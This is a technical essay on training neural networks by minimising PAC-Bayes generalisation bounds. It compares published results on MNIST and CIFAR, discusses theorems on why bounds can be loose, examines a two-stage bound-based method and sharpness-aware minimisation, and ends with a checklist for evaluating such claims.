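Adding 0.3 to a valid bound makes it looser and perhaps vacuous, but its gradient is unchanged, so gradient descent follows the same path to the same posterior. Doubling the bound doesn't move its minimum either. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) makes the same point about rankings, which stay the same under any increasing transformation of the measure.

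Minimising a tighter bound can select a worse posterior. Suppose posterior A has a true error of 2% and posterior B has 5%. One bound gives 30% for A and 33% for B, and another gives 12% for A and 10% for B. The second bound is much tighter for both, but minimising it selects B, which has the higher true error.

Rivasplata and colleagues argue that if a bound is tight and training brings it down to a small value, the risk must be small too, so training can't overfit. That is correct, but it doesn't tell us how much accuracy was lost along the way. To see this, write the bound as $L(Q) + g(Q)$, where $g$ is the slack. Let $\hat Q$ be the posterior that minimises the bound and $Q^*$ the one with the lowest risk. Since the bound is no higher at $\hat Q$ than at $Q^*$,

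$$L(\hat Q) - L(Q^*) \le g(Q^*) - g(\hat Q).$$

When the bound holds, its slack (the bound minus the true error) is never negative, so training on the bound loses at most as much accuracy as the slack at the best posterior. If that slack is half a point, the loss is at most half a point. With data-free priors, the slack on MNIST is more like 15 to 35 points, so the inequality guarantees very little. The loss then depends on how the slack changes from one posterior to another.

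### Objectives ranked by certificate and by test error

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same convolutional MNIST network from a data-free prior with four objectives, with and without a small extra KL coefficient. They computed every certificate from the same theorem, so differences between certificates come from the posteriors and not from the formulas used in training. Here are the eight results in order of KL divergence, with errors and certificates in percent for the stochastic predictor:

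| Objective | KL per example (nats) | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 0.062 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| Quadratic | 0.104 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 21.7 |
| Lambda | 0.126 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Classic, small coefficient | 0.217 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 28.5 |
| Quadratic, small coefficient | 0.217 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 28.2 |
| Lambda, small coefficient | 0.300 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 32.4 |
| Blundell's, coefficient 0.1 | 0.395 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 36.5 |
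| Blundell's, small coefficient | 0.640 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.7 |

Test error falls with each row of the table, but the certificate is lowest in the second row. Rivasplata and colleagues describe tuning the KL coefficient as a search over balls of different sizes around the prior, which seems to fit all eight runs. Training with each objective ends at some distance from the prior, and the choice of objective hardly matters beyond setting that distance. The certificate is lowest at a distance where the network still underfits.

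The slack in the certificate explains this. From the quadratic row to the row for Blundell's objective with coefficient 0.1, training error falls by 4 points. The gap between test and training error grows by only about half a point, but the gap between the certificate and training error grows by 19 points.

Blundell's objective, the training error plus $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}/n$, looks like the one objective here that isn't a bound. In fact it is a bound with a constant left off. Setting $\tau = \eta/n$ in Catoni's bound gives

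$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \eta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{n} + \frac{\eta\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{1}{8\eta},$$

and the last two terms don't depend on $Q$. With $\eta = 0.1$ they come to 1.25, so the network with 1.5% error minimised a valid bound that can never go below 125%. For the small coefficient in the last row the constant is at least 125, and that network was the most accurate of the eight.

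The pattern is even more regular on CIFAR-10, where Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used learnt priors with three architectures and two ways of splitting the data. In all six settings, the four objectives rank in exactly the opposite order by test error as by certificate. With nine layers and half the data for the prior, the certificate rises from 29.0% for the classic objective to 86.3% for Blundell's, while the test error falls from 25.4% to 22.0%. The differences in accuracy are smaller for deeper networks. With 15 layers and 70% of the data for the prior, the test errors span only 0.6 points, while the certificates span 39. The six settings share the same test images, so they are not independent confirmations, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

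### Why lower certificates can still go with lower errors

The best evidence for a link comes from the same paper, in which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues plotted certificates against test errors for more than 600 runs from their grid search. All the runs used the quadratic objective, a convolutional network and learnt priors. They were trained on a tenth of the MNIST training set so that they would differ more in quality. Lower certificates clearly went with lower test errors for the stochastic predictor. The link was weaker for the deterministic predictor, and the points scattered more widely at higher certificates. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. In a second experiment, they fixed the settings and varied the depth and width of a fully connected network, and again saw a roughly linear trend.

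These results are compatible with the table above because the two comparisons vary different things. A search within one objective barely changes the weight on the KL term. It varies how good the prior is and how well the optimiser works, and a poor learning rate makes both the certificate and the test error worse. Changing the objective changes the weight on the KL term, so that a lower training error comes with a higher KL divergence.

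Across all 16 Gaussian MNIST results without the small coefficient (two architectures, two priors, four objectives), the rank correlation between certificate and test error is about +0.65. Within the four groups that share an architecture and a prior, it is −0.8, −0.4, −0.4 and about zero. The pooled correlation is positive mainly because learnt priors beat data-free ones on both measures, which hides the pattern within the groups.

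Another possible reason the certificate tracked the test error across the 600 runs is that it includes something close to a validation error. If half of the 6,000 images were used to train the prior, as in the other MNIST experiments, the certificate was computed on 3,000 images that the prior had never seen. A posterior that stays close to a learnt prior has learnt little from those images either, so its error on them would have tracked the test error much as a validation error does. The experiment therefore supports choosing settings by certificate, but it isn't much evidence that the KL term predicts anything.

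A correlation found in one search should not be expected to hold elsewhere. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) computed more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common hyperparameters. Some measures failed surprisingly and others looked promising. *Position* (2025) argues that many such measures are fragile. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* points out that a measure can predict generalisation well enough to select models yet be useless in a bound.

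### A tighter formula or a tuned coefficient

If the weight on the KL term is what matters, tuning a coefficient in a looser bound could give the same benefit as using a tighter one. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that, at any posterior, a suitable coefficient $\eta$ makes the gradient of a looser objective parallel to that of the exact bound. The exact bound has zero gradient at a minimum, so the looser objective with that $\eta$ also has zero gradient there.

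Zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum, but García-Pérez and colleagues say that it is "more than reasonable" to assume one for good solutions. For the linear objective $\hat L + \eta K$, which has the same minimum as Blundell's, a proof can replace this assumption. If we plot each posterior with $K$ on the horizontal axis and $\hat L$ on the vertical, the points where the exact bound equals $b$ lie on the curve $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L\|b) = K$. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a tangent to it lies below the rest of the curve. If a posterior minimises the exact bound, all the others lie on or above the curve through it, and so on or above the tangent at that posterior. That posterior therefore also minimises $\hat L + \eta K$, where $-\eta$ is the slope of the tangent.

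The simplest objective can therefore reach the minimum of the exact bound, provided that we find the right $\eta$ and gradient descent finds the minimum. We can only assume that the same is true of the classic and quadratic formulas, which are also nonlinear.

García-Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a fully connected MNIST network with a data-free prior. The certificates in the second column use their correction for the mismatch between the surrogate loss and the error rate.

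| Objective | Test error, no correction | Certificate, no correction | Certificate, corrected | Certificate, tuned coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.292 | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.163 | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| Exact | 0.197 | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 |

Without any correction, training with the refined formula gave a lower error certificate and lower test error than training with the exact one, even though the exact bound is tighter by definition. The exact objective did give a lower certificate for the surrogate loss, which it was minimising, but only slightly (0.165 versus 0.167). With a tuned coefficient, the three certificates agree to three decimal places.

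It is unclear how much of that is due to the coefficient. According to the caption, the tuned results are the uncorrected runs with a coefficient added, but the column headings are those of the corrected objectives. If the headings are right, the correction had already closed most of the original gap of 0.090, and tuning closed the remaining 0.020. Either way, tuning helped even the exact objective, which García-Pérez and colleagues argue shouldn't need an arbitrary coefficient. The correction is only approximate, and taking the best of several runs also lowers a certificate a little.

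They don't report test errors for the tuned runs, but the certificates and KL divergences imply a training error of about 11% for all three. Underfitted networks like these have nearly the same error on test images, so the test accuracy was probably similar too. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reached 0.3155 in 2021 with the quadratic objective on a network of the same shape, without a coefficient but with a search over other settings, so perhaps 0.315 is close to the best that independent Gaussians can do here.

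On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues used the correction but no coefficient, and only the exact objective kept the five-layer network from collapsing onto the prior. This is the strongest case for a tighter formula, since the networks trained with the other objectives learnt nothing. But a coefficient might have prevented their collapse. The quadratic and refined bounds lack the factor $1-\hat L$ that reduces the KL penalty in the exact bound. This factor is about 0.1 for an untrained ten-class network, so a coefficient of about 0.1 would have given them the right slope at the start of training.

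Two other formulas were worth testing on this network. García-Pérez and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies each $K$ in the quadratic formula by $1-\hat L$, which is exactly the missing factor, but they didn't train on it. The other is the classic formula, which is older than the quadratic and refined formulas but tighter at the start of training, where they failed. At that point, each prior standard deviation of movement raises the classic bound by about 0.22 percentage points, roughly half as much as it raises the newer bounds.

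A tight formula and a tuned coefficient therefore seem to be partial substitutes. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' results fit this, since the small coefficient cut the difference in test error between the classic and quadratic objectives from 3.6 points to 0.4. (John Shawe-Taylor is an author of both papers, so their experiments aren't fully independent.) Clerico and colleagues' results fit it less well. They also tuned a coefficient, but the classic objective with the surrogate loss still ended well behind the exact one. Their grid may have stopped too high, at 0.5. The classic formula and the surrogate loss both make the KL penalty too heavy, and correcting for both would probably take a coefficient nearer 0.25.

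All of these networks were small by current standards, and García-Pérez and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had at most 316,000 weights. The substitution also applies to certificates. In their MNIST experiment, the exact objective with the correction came within 0.01 of the tuned result without any search over coefficients, which helps someone who wants a certificate. Someone who wants accuracy needs a much smaller coefficient than the one that gives the best certificate, and a tighter formula for the same bound doesn't provide that smaller coefficient.

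### Proofs that some bounds cannot be tight

Several theorems show that whole families of bounds must be loose in some situations. Most of these theorems are about certifying already trained networks, and they apply only partly to training.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on different numbers of MNIST images. They used SGD with a batch size of 1 and stopped when a network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a fixed margin. With $n$ images, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. Two published bounds that depend on such distances grew as $n^{0.68}$, so the bounds got worse with more data.

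A PAC-Bayes bound with a data-free prior would behave somewhat better. Its KL divergence contains the squared distance, which grows as $n^{0.8}$, so the KL per example would shrink as $n^{-0.2}$. Ten times as much data would cut it by 37% at most, while the test error fell by 63%. But these rates describe networks trained by SGD without a penalty on distance. Training on the bound would add that penalty, so the weights would move less.

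Their theorem concerns uniform convergence, which bounds the difference between risk and training error for a whole class of models at once. They make the class as small as possible by including only the models that training produces. Even so, in their main example the bound is nearly vacuous, although every model in the class is accurate.

In the example, a linear classifier receives inputs in which a few coordinates carry the label and a very large number carry only Gaussian noise. It starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per training example. The signal part of the weights then contributes 4 to the margin of every example, where a positive margin means a correct prediction. The noise part contributes about 32 on a training example, because the weights include that example's noise, and almost nothing on a new one. New examples therefore have a margin near 4, and the classifier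 gets nearly all of them right. Flipping the sign of the noise in every training example changes their margins to about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the same classifier gets all the flipped examples wrong. The flipped data set was exactly as likely to occur as the original, so a bound that covers nearly all data sets and all these classifiers at once has to allow for an error near 100%.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell two concentric spheres apart. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the new points. They also proved that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their settings, even though these bounds limit the error only from above.

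They exclude gradient descent with explicit regularisation from their claim. They also suggest that earlier researchers got good bounds for modified networks because compression, further optimisation or added noise suppressed the troublesome part of the weights. Training on a PAC-Bayes bound adds both regularisation and noise, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Training on the exact bound can still fail, as it does in the linear example with a data-free Gaussian prior that has mean zero and the same variance for every weight. An untrained classifier is wrong half the time. By a rough calculation, moving the mean along the signal lowers the error by about $0.2\sqrt K$, and moving it in the direction that most reduces the training error, which mostly memorises noise, lowers it by $0.6\sqrt K$. But the penalty adds $0.7\sqrt K$ to the exact bound, so the bound is lowest at the prior. Minimising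 it therefore leaves the classifier untrained, even though a single pass of gradient descent solves the problem. A learnt prior would avoid this, because a classifier trained on half the examples is already accurate on the other half.

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove a result that does cover training. They consider thresholds, which give one label to every whole number up to some cutoff and the other label to every number above it. Fewer than 50 examples are enough to learn a threshold to within 25% error with 99% confidence. Yet for any learning algorithm, any sample size and any number $N$, there is a distribution of examples on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds $N$ or the risk exceeds 1/4. This holds for every prior, including one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. The result therefore applies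 to algorithms that minimise a PAC-Bayes bound, so none of them can match nearest-neighbour prediction on all these distributions.

The hard distribution depends on the algorithm, so the order in which the two are chosen matters. If the input distribution is known first, a short list of thresholds is accurate enough, and a uniform prior over that list keeps the KL divergence small.

The published NeurIPS review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) objected that Livni and Moran had analysed a bound that is far from the tightest. They replied that a tighter one can fail too, which seems right, since any bound that grows with the KL divergence becomes vacuous when the divergence has no limit. The review also objected that a one-dimensional problem has little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that the result extends to any class containing one-dimensional thresholds,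 including linear classifiers in higher dimensions.

A more serious limitation, which Livni and Moran call perhaps their biggest caveat, is that the effect grows very slowly with the number of possible inputs. For $m$ examples, their formula applies the logarithm to that number $m$ times in succession. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible images of MNIST's size and format, and four natural logarithms reduce that to less than 1. So the theorem implies nothing about such data when there are more than a handful of examples.

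Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that a bound that uses only the training set and the trained model can't be tight for every algorithm and distribution in an overparameterised problem. They call a problem overparameterised if no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration from the available examples. In one version of the result, when the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, any estimate of the risk is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. They acknowledge that it is open to argument whether PAC-Bayes bounds are of this kind, but they think many are.

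Even a bound that also depends on the algorithm cannot be tight on every distribution if the algorithm learns certain rich sets of rules well. For parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s among some chosen input bits is odd, the bound's unavoidable inaccuracy is 1/4. Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for bounds that suit particular combinations of algorithm and distribution.

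One of their arguments concerns a learner that picks, from all the rules that fit the training set, the one with the lowest bound. Suppose the labels follow some true rule. The learner's risk is at most the bound for the rule it picked, which is at most the bound for the true rule. But in an overparameterised problem this learner, like any other, must have high risk for some true rules, so the bound for those rules is large even though their actual risk is zero.

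This rules out a bound that is tight everywhere, but training doesn't require one. By the same chain of inequalities, the learner succeeds whenever the bound for the true rule is small, no matter how loose it is for the models that other algorithms would produce. A bound can therefore be a good objective for the problems people have in practice if its prior favours the rules behind them. This agrees with Picard-Weibel and colleagues' finding that the lowest achievable bound depends on how much probability the prior gives to networks with low training error.

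## Checking a claim that bound-based training matches SGD

Zhang and colleagues make the most direct claim that training on a bound can match SGD. They train the prior's variances along with the posterior, and their abstract says that the method "approximately matches" the test accuracy of ordinary training with optimally tuned regularisers. *Unlocking Tuning-free Generalization*, an earlier version of the work, calls the method "nearly tuning-free". The reported accuracy mostly supports the claim about matching accuracy, but it is much less clear how much of that accuracy is due to the bound.

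### A bound for unclipped losses

Earlier methods clip the cross-entropy and divide it by its largest value, which makes the KL penalty too heavy. Zhang and colleagues leave the loss alone. A bound for a loss with no upper limit needs some other control on how misleading a training set can be, and theirs is a moment term, written $M$ here. Leaving out the correction for training the prior, their bound for a prior of scale $\sigma_0$ is

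$$L(Q)\le\hat L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma n}+\gamma\,M(\sigma_0),$$

where $\gamma$ lies in a range fixed in advance. The proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem carries over to this bound if, for every permitted $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[e^{\gamma n\,(L(w)-\hat L_S(w))}\Big]\le e^{n\gamma^2M(\sigma_0)},$$

where $S$ is a random training set. So $M$ has to be large if networks drawn from the prior often have a training loss well below their true loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, $M=1/8$ is always enough, and the result is Catoni's bound. For an unclipped loss, $M$ depends on the prior. A wide prior produces networks with extreme outputs, whose losses differ greatly from one image to the next, so $M$ grows with the prior scale.

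The bound is smallest when $\gamma=\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta))/(nM)}$. If $\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta)$ is 0.1 nats per example and $M=0.1$, then $\gamma=1$ and the last two terms of the bound add 0.2 to the cross-entropy.

In this bound the KL coefficient is $1/\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues don't let $\gamma$ fall below 0.5, so the coefficient is at most 2 relative to plain cross-entropy. On the same scale, the quadratic objective's coefficient was about 12 in the MNIST run with a data-free prior. The new objective therefore penalizes KL much less, which might improve accuracy whether or not the bound is tighter.

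### Training in two stages

The first stage minimises the bound over the means, the noise on each weight, the prior variances and $\gamma$. The prior is centred on the random initial weights, so no data needs to be set aside for it. This stage also doesn't use a grid of prior scales. Widening the prior reduces the penalty for moving the means but raises $M$, and gradient descent balances the two effects.

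The second stage drops the bound. It freezes the noise levels $\sigma_i$ and continues to train the means on the loss alone:

$$\min_\mu\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\hat L(\mu+\sigma v)\big]\approx\min_\mu\Big[\hat L(\mu)+\tfrac12\sum_i\sigma_i^2h_i\Big].$$

Here $v$ is standard normal noise, $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss along weight $i$, and the approximation holds for small noise. This is ordinary training with noise injection, except that the first stage has chosen a separate noise level for every weight. Noise injection is a familiar regulariser that discourages solutions where the loss curves sharply.

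*PAC-tuning* (2023) uses the same scheme to fine-tune pretrained language models, with one KL term for the pretrained weights and another for the new classifier on top. The paper's reason for the second stage is that minimising the bound usually can't make the classifier fit the data very well. The method also requires turning off dropout.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used ordinary training to learn a prior before they minimised a bound, and Zhang and colleagues used it after minimising one. In both methods, much of the fitting happens in a stage without the KL penalty.

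### What the accuracy figures show

Zhang and colleagues report 85.5% accuracy for a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and take their baselines from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The table also includes ordinary training, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their comparison.

| Training method, nine-layer network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Objectives from earlier bounds, learnt prior | 78–79 |
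| Blundell's objective, learnt prior | 80.1 (83.5 according to Zhang and colleagues) |
| Ordinary training | 80.5 |
| Two-stage method | 85.5 |

The 83.5% accuracy for Blundell's objective appears to be a mistake that makes the new method's lead look smaller than it was. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published six accuracies for this network and objective, covering two data splits and three ways of predicting, and the highest is 80.6%.

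In Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' experiments, the earlier bound objectives were only one or two percentage points worse than ordinary training. With 13 layers and 70% of the data used for the prior, the lambda posterior had a slightly lower error than ordinary training (15.4% against 15.7%). The two-stage method beats Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' ordinary training by five points, but elsewhere Zhang and colleagues claim only to match ordinary training. Some of the five points may therefore come from differences in the training setup. Training the nine-layer network with SGD in Zhang and colleagues' own code would test this.

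They do make that kind of comparison for larger networks:

| Data set | Network | Two-stage method (%) | SGD (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 89.3 | 89.9 | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 68.9 | 64.0 | +4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet121 | 72.2 | 74.0 | −1.8 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of 0.6 points is within sampling error. The loss of 1.8 points is nearly three standard errors and probably real. The gain of 4.9 points is certainly not chance, but it is odd because switching from ResNet18 to DenseNet121 improves SGD by ten points and the two-stage method by only three. Perhaps learned noise suits ResNet18 well, or perhaps the search for SGD settings missed better ones.

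Zhang and colleagues tuned the baselines on the test set, which inflates the baselines' reported accuracy and favours SGD in the comparison. If 30 settings were equally good and made independent mistakes, the highest test accuracy among them would exceed the true accuracy by about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. The real effect is smaller because the models share many mistakes, but it could still account for much of the gap on CIFAR-10 and some of the gap for DenseNet121.

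Zhang and colleagues also found that their method's accuracy was not very sensitive to the batch size or the learning rate. This may be the paper's most useful result for someone who wants to avoid tuning, since every user of SGD has to choose both.

The experiments with data augmentation, where training uses altered copies of each image, are less convincing as tests of the theory because the theorem assumes independent examples, and altered copies of one image are not independent. Zhang and colleagues set the number of examples in the bound to 128 times the real number, an ad hoc choice. For a given $\gamma$, this has the same effect as a KL coefficient of 1/128, or about 0.008. This may well be a good way to train, but it brings back the hand-set coefficient that the method was meant to remove.

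### How much the second stage contributes

Without the second stage, accuracy was about ten points lower. If the nine-layer network lost that much, it would end up near 75%, below the earlier objectives that the full method beats by about seven points. (The comparison is a bit unfair to the first stage, since the earlier objectives started from a learnt prior.)

The bound could still matter indirectly, by providing noise levels that work well in the second stage. One could test this by running the second stage alone, with a single noise level for the whole network, tuned as carefully as the other baselines. If this did as well as the full method, the bound would only be replacing a small search. If the full method did clearly better, the separate noise levels would be useful, and a grid search could not find them because there are millions.

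Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, studied nearly the same kind of training as the second stage. Two of them had worked on the 2024 method. They fixed the noise, trained only the means, and compared this with gradient descent without noise. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all reached flatter solutions and higher test accuracy with noise. These runs had no prior or KL penalty.

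Their explanation concerns the stability of gradient descent. Consider one weight at distance $m$ from the minimum of a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, and a step size $\alpha$. Without noise, a step lowers the loss only if $h<2/\alpha$. Now suppose that each step averages the gradient over $N_s$ noisy copies of the weight, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The step multiplies $m$ by $1-\alpha h$ and adds a random error of variance $\alpha^2h^2\sigma^2/N_s$. The loss then falls on average only if

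$$h<\frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{m^2}{m^2+\sigma^2/N_s}.$$

Ghosh and colleagues write this limit in terms of the gradient, which makes the formula longer. Adding noise or using fewer copies lowers the highest curvature at which training remains stable. A deep network trained by gradient descent tends to settle near its stability limit, so a lower limit leads it to a flatter region. In the experiments, the measured curvature stayed close to the predicted limit.

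This supports the view that noise can improve accuracy without a bound. The evidence is limited, though, because the baseline in these comparisons was gradient descent on the full training set with squared error, which is easier to beat than well-tuned SGD. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes bounds can't fully explain why such methods generalise, and that researchers also need to study the training dynamics. García-Pérez and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its current state will explain why deep learning works so well.

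Ghosh and colleagues also give a reason to think tuning may still matter when training with noise. With a method that learns the noise during training, they consistently got better solutions from larger learning rates and smaller batches. They suggest that poor choices of such settings, rather than flaws in the objective, may explain some of the bad results in the literature. Zhang and colleagues' method may be more robust, but independent replications would make that easier to believe.

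### Whether a guarantee remains

Zhang and colleagues report no certificate for the final model. They could have computed one, since the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem covers any posterior, including the one the second stage produces. The usual certificate for the error rate, with a correction for the choice of prior variances, would not involve $M$. It would probably be very loose, because the second stage removes the penalty that keeps the KL divergence down. García-Pérez and colleagues minimised a bound throughout training and still got certificates of about 74% on CIFAR-10 with data-free priors.

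Another problem with the bound on the cross-entropy is that $M$ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the training data, using ten networks drawn from the prior. Their estimate could be too low, and they don't bound its error.

The error could be large, because the condition on $M$ averages an exponential that grows with $n$, and rare networks can dominate the average. Suppose that 99% of the networks drawn from the prior satisfy the condition with $M=0.5$, but the other 1% require $M=2$. With 50,000 examples and $\gamma=0.5$, the condition for the whole prior then requires an $M$ of almost exactly 2. A sample of ten networks would include none of that 1% about 90% of the time.

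A finite $M$ may not exist. In a plain ReLU network, the outputs grow roughly with the product of the sizes of the weights in each layer, and the cross-entropy on misclassified images grows with the outputs. With three or more layers of Gaussian weights, the probability of very large products falls too slowly for the exponential average to be finite. This matters little for training, because the networks responsible are so rare that no one will ever draw one. Truncating the prior or clipping the loss at some high value would guarantee a finite $M$, but an estimate from ten draws would still not be a proven upper limit on it.

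Other researchers have also tried to avoid clipping. *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses* (Casado, Ortega and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound whose free parameter can be optimised exactly, but it is an oracle bound like Pitas and Arbel's, so users can't compute it. *PAC-DP* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes training to diffusion policies, which control robots by turning random noise into actions step by step. It puts a coefficient on the KL term and leaves the squared error unclipped. Its stated reason is that the loss falls below 1 after a few iterations and stays there. This is a sensible reason to expect clipping to make little difference to training, but it doesn't satisfy the theorem, which needs a limit on the loss for every example and every network the prior can produce.

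*Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) handles this more carefully. It trains networks to speed up a method for solving optimisation problems. Each network includes a step that forces its output into a fixed box, so the outputs stay bounded whatever the weights are. The paper also lists what the user must fix before training: the prior variance, the constants in the loss, the number of steps, the failure probability and the size of a grid for the bound's free parameter. After training, the user can check whether the grid was large enough to include the best value.

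Zhang and colleagues' method has fixed constants, including the lower limit on $\gamma$ and a lower limit on the prior variance. The second limit differs between architectures, so anyone with a new architecture has to choose it. If they chose it by looking at results, the bound would need only a tiny correction, for the reasons given in the section on tuning. Choosing it this way would more seriously weaken the claim that the method needs almost no tuning.

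### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known training method with a PAC-Bayes motivation is probably sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. At each step it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes two gradient computations instead of one. The quantity it tries to minimise is the worst training loss within the radius,

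$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\hat L(w+\epsilon).$$

The argument for this begins with a prior centred on zero and a posterior that adds Gaussian noise to the trained weights $w$. As in Dziugaite and Roy's work, a union bound covers a grid of prior variances. The proof then replaces the average loss under noise with the worst loss within a radius that contains nearly all the noise. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) writes out a similar bound in full. For a network with $k$ weights, with $\rho$ as the radius, it has the form

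$$L(w)\le\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\hat L(w+\epsilon)+\sqrt{\frac{k\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log n}{k}}\big)^2\Big)+4\log\frac n\delta+\tilde O(1)}{n-1}}.$$

For a deep network, the second term is very large. According to the original paper, the bound exceeds 1 when $\|w\|^2>\rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$. With 50,000 images and 11 million weights, roughly the size of ResNet18, the bound exceeds 1 unless the radius is more than seven times the length of the weight vector. In practice, people use a radius of around 0.05. If the weight vector had a length of 20, the second term would be at least 25, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

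The bound therefore can't explain why 0.05 is a good radius. Users tune the radius, and *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius* (2024) proposes learning it during training. Like the KL coefficient in bound-based training, the radius appears in the theory but gets its value from experiments.

PAC-Bayes covers only the noisy network, so the derivation also needs an assumption to reach the ordinary one. It assumes that adding noise to the weights does not lower the true loss on average. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) states this assumption and notes that the original paper made a similar one. It is plausible for a trained network, but nobody can check it without knowing the true loss. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' results suggest that it is roughly right for error rates. Removing the noise usually lowered the test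 error or left it almost the same, though for one 15-layer network the error rose from 16.2% to 16.4%, which could easily be chance.

A bigger gap in the argument is the move from average loss to worst loss. Near a minimum, random noise of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\rho^2/2$ times the average curvature over all $k$ directions, while the worst perturbation of the same length raises it by about $\rho^2/2$ times the largest curvature. PAC-Bayes requires only the average. Replacing it with the worst case keeps the bound valid but makes it looser, so the proof gives no reason to prefer SAM to plain weight noise.

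The 2025 paper takes a similar step. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each weight, the average increase in loss is $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the curvatures. The paper's bound replaces that sum with $k$ times the largest curvature, where $k$ is the number of weights. In a network with 11 million weights where the sum is 100 times the largest curvature, the resulting term is 110,000 times too big. Penalising the largest curvature may still be a good idea, but the support for it has to come from experiments. Ghosh and colleagues point to another possible explanation of SAM's success, since SAM, like weight noise, lowers the curvature at which training remains stable.

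SAM is valued for its test accuracy, so the lack of a useful certificate is no reason to avoid it. However, its success is not evidence that minimising PAC-Bayes bounds works.

### A checklist for similar claims

1. Find out where the prior's centre and scale came from. Pretraining data, initial weights and limits that differ between architectures are all part of the prior.
2. Check the data split. The $n$ in a certificate must be the number of independent examples the prior didn't use, without augmented copies.
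3. Count the settings searched, including untried options for the prior and any constants that changed between experiments.
4. Ask which data the researchers used to select the reported run, and whether they used the same kind of data for the baselines.
5. Recompute the certificate from the training error, the KL divergence, $n$ and $\delta$. If the bound contains an estimated quantity such as $M$, look for a proven limit on the estimation error. If there is no certificate for the final model, treat the result purely as a claim about accuracy.
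6. Make sure that the certificate and the test error belong to the same predictor, stochastic or deterministic.
7. Look for an ordinary baseline with the same architecture, augmentation and tuning effort. If part of the method trains without the bound, there should also be a run with that part alone.
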